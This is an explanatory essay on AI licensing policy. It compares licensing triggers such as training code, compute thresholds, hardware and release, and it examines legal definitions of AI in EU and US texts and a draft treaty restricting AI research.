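# Regulating AI training code or training compute: where licensing thresholds should apply

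## Training code, training runs and chips: what a licence could attach to

Under proposed AI licensing schemes, a developer would need a government's permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. A licensing law cannot sensibly cover every program that learns from data, because students, hobbyists and ordinary businesses run such programs every day. It therefore needs a threshold above which developers need a licence, and its drafters must decide what to measure.

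In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, recommended licensing to a US Senate subcommittee. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later proposed an oversight body that would license companies to deploy advanced general-purpose models. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created the first legal duties tied to the amount of computation in a training run. President Trump revoked the order on entering office (Institute for Law & AI, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). The European Union's AI Act set a similar compute threshold in 2024. Both measures required steps such as reporting and testing, but not a licence. In June 2026 another US executive order set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order's text rules out reading it as authorising mandatory licensing.

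### From code to weights

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Training code is the program that sets those numbers. A language model is trained on text cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The program starts with random weights, runs a batch of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real text, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats the process with the next batch. One execution of the program, on particular data and hardware, is a training run. Chips do the arithmetic, electricity powers and cools them, and the run produces a file of weights.

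Most of the computation happens in pre-training, the long run on broad data that gives a model its general abilities. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning on narrower data and other methods that usually need far less computation, and deploy it. Running the finished model to produce answers, called inference, requires its weights but not its training data.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which has a top speed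 of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Real runs are slower because chips wait for memory and for each other. *Estimation*, a methods page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts typical utilisation (the share of top speed achieved) in large runs at 30–50%.

A legal threshold in FLOP applies to a training run regardless of the hardware used, so a slow cluster can reach it by running for long enough. A threshold in FLOP/s instead applies to whoever holds the hardware, whether they use it to train models, answer users' questions or leave it idle.

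For language models there is a simple estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token for the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The 6 counts the operations for one weight as the program processes one token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the program multiplies an input by the weight and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. In the backward pass, which works out the corrections, it calculates how the error would change with the weight, so that it can adjust the weight, and how the error would change with the input, so that it can correct the layers before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds 4 more. *All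 the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, does the same count with whole matrices. If N tokens pass through a matrix of P × M weights, the forward pass takes 2NPM operations and the backward pass 4NPM. PM is the number of weights, so the total is 6 × parameters × tokens. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for programming, derives the same figure for the model's linear layers.

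The estimate ignores most of the computation used for attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others in the passage. That computation grows with the length of the passage, but according to the textbook, in a model that represents each token with about 8,000 numbers, it exceeds the rest of the computation only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, the estimate should use the number of active parameters. If a developer goes over the same data twice, the tokens count twice. None of this matters much when the runs being compared differ by factors of thousands or millions.

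### One program at two scales

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed how cheap a small training run had become. His llm.c, a program of about 4,000 lines, trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in 90 minutes on one server with eight A100 chips. The run cost about $20, as Willison reported in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). The model has 124 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens, so the run took an estimated 7 × 10^18 FLOP. As a rough check, eight A100s at top speed could perform 1.3 × 10^19 operations in 90 minutes, which implies a utilisation of about 55%. That is a little above the usual range for large runs, as expected for a single server.

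Now suppose a company uses the same program to train a model of 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That model size is realistic, as the textbook chapter *Computational Foundations* puts the largest language models at over a trillion parameters. The training run would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, some 16 million times as much.

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1 trillion |
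| Training tokens | 10 billion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute | about 7 × 10^18 FLOP | about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Layers and width | 12 and 768 | for instance 128 and 25,600 |
| Time on one eight-chip server | 90 minutes | roughly 2,800 years |
| Cost at the same price per operation | $20 | about $320 million |

To finish the large run in 100 days, the company would need about 110,000 A100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. It would also need a lot of electricity. By Epoch AI's formula, which includes servers and cooling, 100,000 of NVIDIA's newer H100 chips draw about 138 megawatts.

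Training code hardly changes as models get larger. Kaplan and colleagues give the size of a standard transformer as roughly 12 × layers × width², excluding the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Replacing 12 layers and a width of 768 with 128 layers and a width of 25,600 therefore produces a trillion-parameter model. A programmer would change those two settings and a few others, such as the size of each correction, and give the program more data. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight models of one design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Compute rose about 1,400-fold from the smallest to the largest, and the design was the same as GPT-2's except for a changed attention pattern.

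Unlike the small run, large runs need code for spreading a model over many machines. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, enough to fill 25 chips like the 80-gigabyte ones in Karpathy's server. The intermediate results needed for the backward pass take up still more. In the textbook's example, with 64 layers and 4 million tokens in a batch, they come to about 84 terabytes if the program saves them all. OpenAI therefore split GPT-3 both between layers and within individual matrix multiplications. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes software of this type, which its developers used for a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Microsoft, working with NVIDIA, then used it for a model with 17 billion.

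Code that can divide a model among thousands of chips takes serious engineering to write, and it is a better sign of large ambitions than the training loop is. It is still a weak sign, because the same code can divide a model among four chips. The length of a program is no guide either. Karpathy's *nanoGPT* trains a small GPT-2 with a loop of about 300 lines and a model definition of about 300 more. His later nanochat has around 8,000 lines because it includes everything needed for a small ChatGPT-style system, which costs as little as $100 to train (Willison, *nanochat*).

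### Five places for a trigger

A legislature could attach a licence to the code itself, so that nobody may write, share or run a training program without permission. In the example, that rule would cover both the $20 run and the $320 million run. A legislature could also license the people who write the code, as states license doctors. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) mentions calls for professional licences in data science and machine learning.

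The licence could instead attach to the training run. A developer would need permission before starting any run above a stated amount of compute, which it can estimate from the planned number of parameters and tokens. The usual reason for requiring a licence this early is that thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release, or its developer could use it without releasing it widely.

A licence could also attach to hardware, with the duty falling on those who buy advanced chips or operate large clusters. Microsoft's blueprint for AI regulation proposed licences for data centres as well as for large models. Executive Order 14110 had a reporting rule for clusters above a threshold in FLOP/s, and another for training runs.

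A law can also attach a licence to the company rather than the technology. The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, would require generative AI platforms to hold an operating licence if they have enough monthly users and annual sales, regardless of how they trained their models.

The last stage at which a licence could apply is release, when a developer offers a model to the public or hands over its weights. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework sets its licence there. An agency can directly test a finished model but not a planned one. By then, however, the weights exist and someone can copy them. The scale of use also becomes a consideration separate from training compute. Inference needs only the forward pass, about 2 operations per parameter per token, so the trillion-parameter model would have to process 60 trillion tokens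 in service to match the compute used to train it.

### Licences and lighter duties

Guha and colleagues define a licence as authorisation for an activity that the law otherwise prohibits. An official reviews the application and may refuse it. For instance, a company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must send its studies to the Food and Drug Administration and wait for a decision.

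Registration also gives the government information, often as a condition of going ahead, but filing is normally enough. People who agree to act for a foreign government in the United States register with the Department of Justice within ten days, and no official has to judge the merits of the work. Notification is narrower because the developer tells an authority only about a particular fact or event, as the EU AI Act requires when a general-purpose model crosses its compute threshold. Disclosure gives information to the public. An audit checks a system, or a company's claims about it, against a standard, and the auditor may be an employee, a customer or an outsider. A developer must pass an audit before starting work only if a law requires it.

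A rule's name is an unreliable guide to how it works. US pesticide "registration" works as a licence because officials weigh costs and benefits, and Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure rule can be so expensive to obey that it works as a ban. In practice, a rule is a licence if a developer may not lawfully begin until an official has agreed.

A badly placed threshold does more damage in a licensing law than in a notification law. If a harmless project falls above the threshold, a notification law only requires the team to fill in a form, but a licensing law stops the project until an agency decides, and a small team may not be able to wait that long. Guha and colleagues warn that onerous licensing could amount to a partial ban and would favour established companies.

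### Catching too much and too little

A threshold can go wrong in two ways, as a fairground height limit shows. The operator measures height because testing whether the safety bar will hold each rider would take too long. The limit excludes some short, stocky adults whom the bar would hold. Lawyers call such a rule over-inclusive because it covers cases that do not pose the risk. The limit also admits some tall, thin children who could slip out, which makes it under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases that do pose the risk. Raising the limit would exclude more of these children, but also more stocky adults.

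AI licensing involves the same trade-off. A licence for training code is far too broad, since a student's 90-minute run would need one just as the largest project in the industry would. A FLOP threshold easily separates those two runs but would miss some dangerous models that need little compute. Guha and colleagues cite a drug-discovery model that, in under six hours on an in-house server, generated 40,000 molecules scored as toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Heim and Koessler accept that a low compute threshold may cover too much and a high one too little, but they favour compute as a first filter because regulators can measure it cheaply and early. Any trigger will cover some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, so the choice depends on how well each trigger separates dangerous projects from ordinary programming and how much it costs to enforce.

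## Defining artificial intelligence in law without covering ordinary software

A licensing rule based on a compute threshold still needs a definition of AI, because weather services and physics laboratories also perform enormous numbers of operations. Lawmakers usually specify which computations count by defining "artificial intelligence" or "AI model". If the compute threshold is low, or there is none, the definition alone determines who needs a licence.

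Five programs are enough to test a definition. The simplest is a spreadsheet formula that adds up a year's sales and multiplies the total by a tax rate. The second is a regression line that an estate agent fits to past sales to predict a flat's price from its floor area. The fitting method, least squares, calculates the line's slope and intercept from the data. The third is a chess engine that uses minimax search. It looks several moves ahead, scores each resulting position with a formula that a programmer wrote, and picks the move with the best result against good replies. The fourth is a spam filter trained on emails that people had labelled. The fifth, a large language model, is the only serious candidate for a licence.

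### The EU's list of techniques

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to define an AI system by the techniques used to build it. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council working paper with comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, reproduces the wording. The definition covered software that was developed with a technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

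That last entry extended the definition far beyond what most people would call AI. The estate agent's line qualified on two grounds, because least squares is both a statistical method and an optimisation method. The chess engine qualified because it searches, as would a route planner. The tax formula stayed outside the definition, but a formula that averages last year's sales to forecast next month's was arguably covered, since an average is a statistic. *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a Minimize Regret blog post published less than two weeks after the proposal, concluded that the list included everything and welcomed its breadth.

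A list has advantages. Programmers know which techniques they have used, and the proposal would have let the Commission amend the annex without a new law. The broad definition would also have placed little burden on most people, because the proposal's heavy duties applied to particular uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. But a law that required a licence to develop any "AI system" in this sense would have required the estate agent to get one before fitting a line.

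### The final Article 3(1)

The AI Act of 2024 replaced the list with a description. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides Article 3(1) into seven elements, six of which exclude almost no software. An AI system must be "machine-based", as all software is. It must operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which the Commission considers satisfied if the system turns manually entered inputs into an output that no person exactly specified. It "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. Its objectives can be explicit or implicit. Its outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they only need to be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

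The remaining element is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, contrasts this with "simpler traditional software systems" and with rules "defined solely by natural persons". It names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible, but not statistics, search or optimisation.

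The tax formula is clearly outside this definition, because a person wrote the whole rule. The spam filter and the language model are clearly inside. The regression line is harder to classify. Nobody chose its slope by hand, which suggests inference from data, but mathematicians were using least squares two centuries ago and few programs are simpler or more traditional. The chess engine is just as hard to classify, because a programmer wrote both the search procedure and the scoring formula, yet the program draws conclusions from encoded knowledge about chess.

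The Commission's guidelines place four groups of systems outside the definition: aids to mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good answers quickly) and simple prediction. Database queries, sales dashboards and spreadsheets without AI features count as basic data processing. The guidelines' example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that uses minimax. A program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average counts as simple prediction. The guidelines list linear and logistic regression under optimisation, on the ground that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. The wording is ambiguous and could exclude only systems that speed up regression, but the explanation that follows makes more sense if regression itself is excluded.

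These answers are hard to reconcile. The guidelines count "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based AI techniques, then exclude the chess engine. They describe basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, although regression learns its numbers from data. The worst conflict concerns logistic regression, a relative of the estate agent's line that produces a probability. It is a standard way to build a spam filter, and the guidelines give a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example of an AI system that uses supervised learning. The guidelines therefore include a filter built with logistic regression because of its function but exclude it because of its method. Lenders have long used the same method for credit scoring, which the Act treats as a high-risk use.

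Two of the Commission's tests would also be hard to apply in a licensing law. One treats long-established use as a sign that a system is only basic data processing, so a program could fall outside the definition after years of use, even if its workings and risks had not changed. The other excludes a machine-learning system if a basic statistical rule could achieve the same performance. A developer would have to build both the system and the rule to find out, and would by then have completed the activity that needed a licence.

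The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. The Court has already received a case about ordinary calculation software. In November 2024 a Sofia court referred the case of a telephone customer with unpaid bills, who argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees came under the Act's rules on automated decisions. The referral contained 17 questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Sofia court later sent ten more questions in another case, according to EU Law Radar. The first was whether software that helps a court expert prepare a report is a high-risk AI system. The European Parliament adopted a revision of the Act in June 2026, but Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

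### The OECD wording and its American relatives

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a shorter definition in 2019, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. The OECD revised this definition in 2023, and the EU's final text closely follows the revision. The 2019 version does not require inference. Read literally, it covers a spreadsheet cell that displays "reorder" when stock falls below ten, because the cell makes a recommendation for a human-defined objective. It also covers the regression line, which makes predictions, and the chess engine, which makes decisions, but probably not the tax formula.

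The American statutory definition, in 15 U.S.C. 9401 (*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2024), starts with nearly the same sentence. It then adds that AI systems use inputs to perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and use those models to formulate options. If a system must do all of these things to qualify, the definition excludes the reorder cell and probably the chess engine, since a programmer supplied its model of the game. It still covers the regression line, although "perceive" is an odd word for a program that reads a column of floor areas. But the added sentence comes after the definition proper, so a court could read it as a description of typical systems.

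A wider American definition comes from the 2018 defence authorisation act, whose text appears in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan repeated its first four parts almost word for word in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives. Artificial intelligence there "includes any of the following":

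- a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that can learn from experience and improve with data;
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- a system designed to think or act like a human;
- a "set of techniques, including machine learning", designed to approximate a cognitive task.

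"Cognitive task" has no obvious lower limit. Adding up a column of figures is a cognitive task that clerks once did for a living, so even the tax formula might count. The word "techniques" causes a different problem, because a technique is a method that can appear in a textbook before anyone has built a system with it. A law that required a licence to develop "artificial intelligence" in this sense could cover a mathematician working out a better method on paper.

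In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed published policy documents to compare how the two groups defined AI. The researchers favoured definitions based on technical function, while policymakers more often compared systems with human thinking and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues point out that functional definitions cover more of the technology already in use, whereas definitions based on human-like ability mainly describe machines that did not yet exist. A legislature that relies on the human comparison may therefore regulate an imagined future system and miss a current one. Language models have brought existing systems closer to human-like ability since 2020, but the comparison still doesn't help a legislature decide whether software that fits a regression line counts as AI.

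### What counts as a model

The June draft's safety duties apply to developers of frontier models, so they do not depend on the draft's definition of artificial intelligence alone. A frontier model is a kind of foundation model, which is a kind of "artificial intelligence model". The draft defines an artificial intelligence model as the "set of parameter values or weights" that a machine-learning process has calculated from training data and that specify a mathematical function from input data to output predictions.

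This definition separates learned programs from written ones much better, because it refers to a particular object. The tax formula and the chess engine have no learned weights, although many modern chess engines score positions with a small neural network, whose weights would be a model. The definition also excludes training code, which produces weights but does not contain them. The regression line is still a doubtful case. Its slope and intercept are parameters calculated from data, and whether they form an AI model depends on whether least squares is a "machine learning process", a term the draft does not define. The US Code describes machine learning as an application of AI that lets systems "automatically learn and improve" from data without explicit programming, which is loose enough to include least squares.

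Obernolte then removed this definition. His *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill of July 2026, relies on 15 U.S.C. 9401 for the meaning of "artificial intelligence model", but in the 2024 edition of the Code that section defines artificial intelligence and machine learning, not an AI model. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no provision that would add a definition. Unless Congress adds one, the bill's definition of a foundation model will depend on a term with no statutory meaning. An agency could borrow the definition in the revoked Executive Order 14110, but it is very wide. The order defined an AI model as a component that "uses computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, and all five programs use computational techniques.

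| Definition | Tax formula in a spreadsheet | Regression line | Search-based chess engine | Spam filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU proposal, 2021 | Out, though an average might be in | In | In | In | In |
| AI Act, Article 3(1) with recital 12 | Out | Unclear | Unclear | In | In |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Out | Apparently out | Out, though search methods are in | In, but unclear if built with logistic regression | In |
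| OECD, 2019 | Probably out, though a "reorder" cell might be in | In | In | In | In |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Probably out | Probably in | Unclear | In | In |
| June 2026 draft, "artificial intelligence" | Unclear | In | In | In | In |
| June 2026 draft, "artificial intelligence model" | Out | Unclear | Out | In | In |
| June 2026 draft, "foundation model" | Out | Out | Out | Out | In |

Disputes about these definitions usually concern the programs on the left of the table, such as spreadsheets and regression. The last two columns matter more for licensing, because every definition of AI, and the definition of a model, puts a spam filter in the same class as a large language model. Both learn from data, so better wording about inference or learning cannot separate them, and a licensing law needs some further limit.

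### Exclusion lists and limits by use

Some legislatures list the types of ordinary software their laws don't cover. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion, excludes junk email filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators, spreadsheets and databases. Colorado's AI law, as the state legislature passed it in 2024, had a longer list that included calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, video games and spam filters.

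Both lists are conditional. New York's exclusion covers only tools that do not automate or support discretionary decisions and do not materially affect people. Colorado's did not exempt a listed technology that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. These conditions make sense because an employer can rank applicants in a spreadsheet, and the ranking affects them just as much as one from specialised software would.

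An unconditional exclusion would be easy to abuse because it depends on what a product is called, not what it does. In 2024 the software developer Ishan Anand built the smallest version of GPT-2 in an Excel workbook, using ordinary spreadsheet functions for the model's calculations. A blanket exemption for spreadsheets would cover that workbook. The European Commission avoids this by excluding only spreadsheet software without AI features, but then the reader has to know what AI is before applying the exclusion. Lists of excluded software can still reassure people who run plainly harmless programs, but they do not settle the difficult cases, and someone has to update them when new kinds of software appear.

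A legislature can also keep a broad definition and attach duties only to certain uses, as the AI Act does for most systems. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. This approach works well for the regression line, since the estate agent can fit one freely, while a bank that uses one to decide on loans may have obligations. It works less well for a licence to train a language model, because the model has no users before training and its developer may intend it for thousands of purposes. A use-based rule could govern what customers later do with the model, but the developer could not determine from it whether to apply for a licence before training.

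### Generality and the compute floor

The term "foundation model" adds the missing limit without naming a use. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act define it as an AI model that was trained on a broad data set, is designed for "generality of output", and is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A spam filter fails at least the last two requirements because it produces one kind of verdict and does one job. The regression line fails for the same reasons, while the large language model meets all three requirements.

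A very small language model also meets the generality requirement. Karpathy's $20 version of GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of text, can produce text on any subject, and can be adapted to other tasks through fine-tuning. The requirement therefore excludes narrow programs but still covers student projects. To exclude those, the American bills add a compute threshold, which is the only part of the definition that separates large general-model projects from small ones. They define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 13 million times the compute of Karpathy's run.

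A floor of 10^26 operations would already exclude almost all ordinary software, such as spam filters, so the generality requirement would matter mainly when a company trained a very large model for a single purpose, such as driving cars or forecasting the weather. The wording would probably exempt such a model, which is sensible for weather forecasting but less so for biology. The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents was narrow, and the words "generality of output" would exempt a successor even if its developer used as much compute as the largest language models. The terms "broad", "generality" and "wide range" are also imprecise. For example, a data set of every known protein is broad in one sense, but it contains only one type of data. A law with criminal penalties would need more exact terms, because US courts can strike down such a law for vagueness.

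Other versions of the generality requirement have different gaps. The EU's term "general-purpose AI model", as defined in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, covers models that developers can build into many kinds of product, except those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. That exception would defeat a licence for training, because every model is in development before its release. Executive Order 14110 had two complementary definitions of a "dual-use foundation model", according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. One covered models with tens of billions of parameters that showed, or could easily achieve, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. This definition is closer to the danger itself, but an agency cannot test a model's performance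 before it is trained.

*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), sent to a California working group on frontier AI, says a legal definition should track the risk, be hard to evade, make clear to developers whether it covers them, and adapt as the technology changes. They consider compute a clear measure, since projects usually differ by factors of ten or more, but a less adaptable one. They recommend using it as a first filter, with capability tests as a second. The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have a federal agency write a definition based on capabilities, with a process for updating it, because it considers the current definitions "unmoored from technical realities".

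A capability definition can make it very unclear which models a law covers. The June 2026 US executive order on sharing models with federal evaluators has no public definition of the "covered frontier models" it concerns. National security officials are to identify them with a classified test of cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. A secret threshold may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but under compulsory licensing a developer could break the law without any means of knowing it.

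### The Center for AI Policy's early definition

The fullest public argument about a licensing definition took place in 2023, when the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group in Washington, announced itself on the forum LessWrong. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* (2023) called for a federal authority that would monitor hardware and license "frontier AI". A model would meet the group's definition by reaching any one of several thresholds, which included a number of parameters, a training cost, about 1 trillion training tokens, and a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. The Center said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

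Critics in the comments replied that the token threshold alone covered nearly every language model of the previous six months, including Llama, Falcon and StarCoder. The objection is sound, since training a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/2,400 of the 10^26 threshold in the later American bills. The exam threshold was also low. One commenter counted dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Meta's freely downloadable model, that already scored above 70%. Another searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for "Llama-2", found 3,276 models, and argued that the government would have to review each of them.

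As concessions, the Center's drafter dropped the token criterion, promised to exempt existing open models, and reworded the claim about who would be affected to include people working with the big laboratories' models. He defended the exam-score threshold, which he had set just above Llama 2's score of 68.9%. He reasoned that anyone wanting a weaker model could use Llama 2, while a stronger one might be developed into something dangerous.

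His main, more general defence was that the definition was wide because it set which models the agency had authority over, not which ones it would restrict. He argued that nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so the law should cover every model that might be dangerous and exempt the clearly harmless ones through a fast-track process.

That distinction holds for some laws. The AI Act places no duties on many of the systems it covers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but a developer subject to that power may continue until the Secretary acts. One of the Center's critics accepted this point, writing that a "stop button" would not cause the same problems if officials used it rarely.

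The defence fails for a licence, because a developer covered by the definition may not begin until the agency agrees. The fast track would shorten the wait but would still require an application and a decision. If an official spent one working day on each of the 3,276 Llama-2 models, the reviews would take about 13 years. A critic predicted that an agency with so many requests would either scrutinise them all and become widely hated, or approve them all without looking. The exam criterion made matters worse, because someone fine-tuning a model could not know whether the law required a licence until they had finished and seen the model's score.

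The reply could work if the exemption were automatic. Weil and colleagues distinguish exemptions that apply automatically, or that developers can certify for themselves, from those that need a regulator's approval. With an automatic exemption, the outer definition would mark only the agency's potential reach, as the drafter intended. The exemption's wording would become the real threshold, so it would have to be as precise as any other threshold.

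The drafter was right to worry about an overly narrow definition. Another commenter illustrated the difficulty by supposing that 10^27 operations with 2023 methods would be dangerous, and that better methods halve the compute needed each year. After ten years, 10^24 operations would be enough, and a threshold that low would affect a large share of the people working on language models.

The Center soon planned to divide covered models into tiers and require only reporting for the lower ones. Its later model law, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, is even closer to the critics' position. According to the Center for AI Policy, it exempts narrow AI and any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. At the price Karpathy paid for his small run, $1 billion buys nearly 4 × 10^26 operations.

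## Licensing training code and AI research

A compute threshold limits only one of the three inputs that make AI models more capable. The other two are data and algorithms (the methods in the training code). If a law caps the number of operations in a training run but does not restrict research, researchers will keep finding ways to train more capable models within the cap. The strongest argument for regulating software is that a fixed threshold will eventually stop working unless the law also slows this research.

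The fullest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. In November 2025 four of its staff published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which gives three reasons for restricting research. First, the compute needed for a given capability falls by an estimated factor of three each year on average, so a model that takes 10^24 operations now would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Second, a single discovery can cut the requirement suddenly. The transformer alone cut it by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Third, a method outside today's deep learning might need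 so little hardware that a compute limit would never apply to it.

If efficiency kept improving, people could eventually train a dangerous model on ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

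### An export licence for one training program

The United States has already required a licence for one kind of training code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (January 2020) controlled exports of certain programs that train neural networks to find objects in satellite and similar images. A program needed a licence only if it did all four of these things: let users mark sample objects, such as vehicles, in a graphical interface; evened out the samples' scale, colour and rotation; trained a network on those samples; and detected objects by matching rotational patterns.

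The licence requirement applied to exports to every country except Canada. According to the law firm WSGR, it also applied to showing the source code to most foreign nationals inside the United States. Americans could still write and run such programs domestically without a licence. The control was temporary, and Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported its second and last ordinary one-year extension. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official table lists 6 January 2023 as the date the control would lapse unless the agency reclassified or reissued it.

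The drafters protected ordinary programming by describing a single product in great detail. This also made the rule easy to avoid, because read literally it did not cover a version without the graphical interface. The narrow wording still left some doubt about what was covered. Mondaq's *Commerce Zooms In On AI Software For Geospatial Imagery Analysis* notes that "specially designed" can sometimes cover software that is merely capable of use with such networks, so exporters had to examine each program's other intended uses.

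### What Article VIII restricts

MIRI's draft takes the opposite approach and defines what it restricts by the likely effect. Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed;
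- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the treaty's compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The draft leaves research on particular applications unrestricted if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

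All restricted research is either controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to review by the treaty organisation's Research Controls division. They must prevent prohibited research, and may not fund, host, teach or publish it. Neither category involves a licence in the strict sense, but Article IV of the draft does require one for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. A government would report such a run in advance and hand over all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both countries' inspectors would have to agree in writing before training began.

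The Research Controls division, on which every member country has a representative, decides what counts as controlled or prohibited research and can change the definitions. The United States and China can each veto a change. But if waiting would be a security risk, the treaty organisation's director-general can change the definitions immediately for up to 30 days, so a lawful project could become prohibited overnight. Each country must have penalties strong enough to deter violations.

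Researchers would often not know which side of the boundary a project was on. Nobody knows how much compute a new method will save until someone has tested it, and "significantly" and "dramatically" have no numerical thresholds. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and an experiment on a small model cannot measure progress towards that. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

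Article IV requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 operations, but Article VIII has no compute floor. A student could repeat Karpathy's $20 run freely, but using the same run to test a much better training method might be prohibited research. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and want their own to be as narrow as possible, though they expect these restrictions to be somewhat broad within AI.

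### Checking code, plans, papers and laboratories

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance. Eight concern secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves high-risk, five rely on monitoring chips, and three are meant to stop capable models and methods from spreading. High-risk organisations include today's leading AI developers and others whose lawful work resembles restricted research. Four of the twelve mechanisms for these organisations show most clearly how a licence for code would affect programmers.

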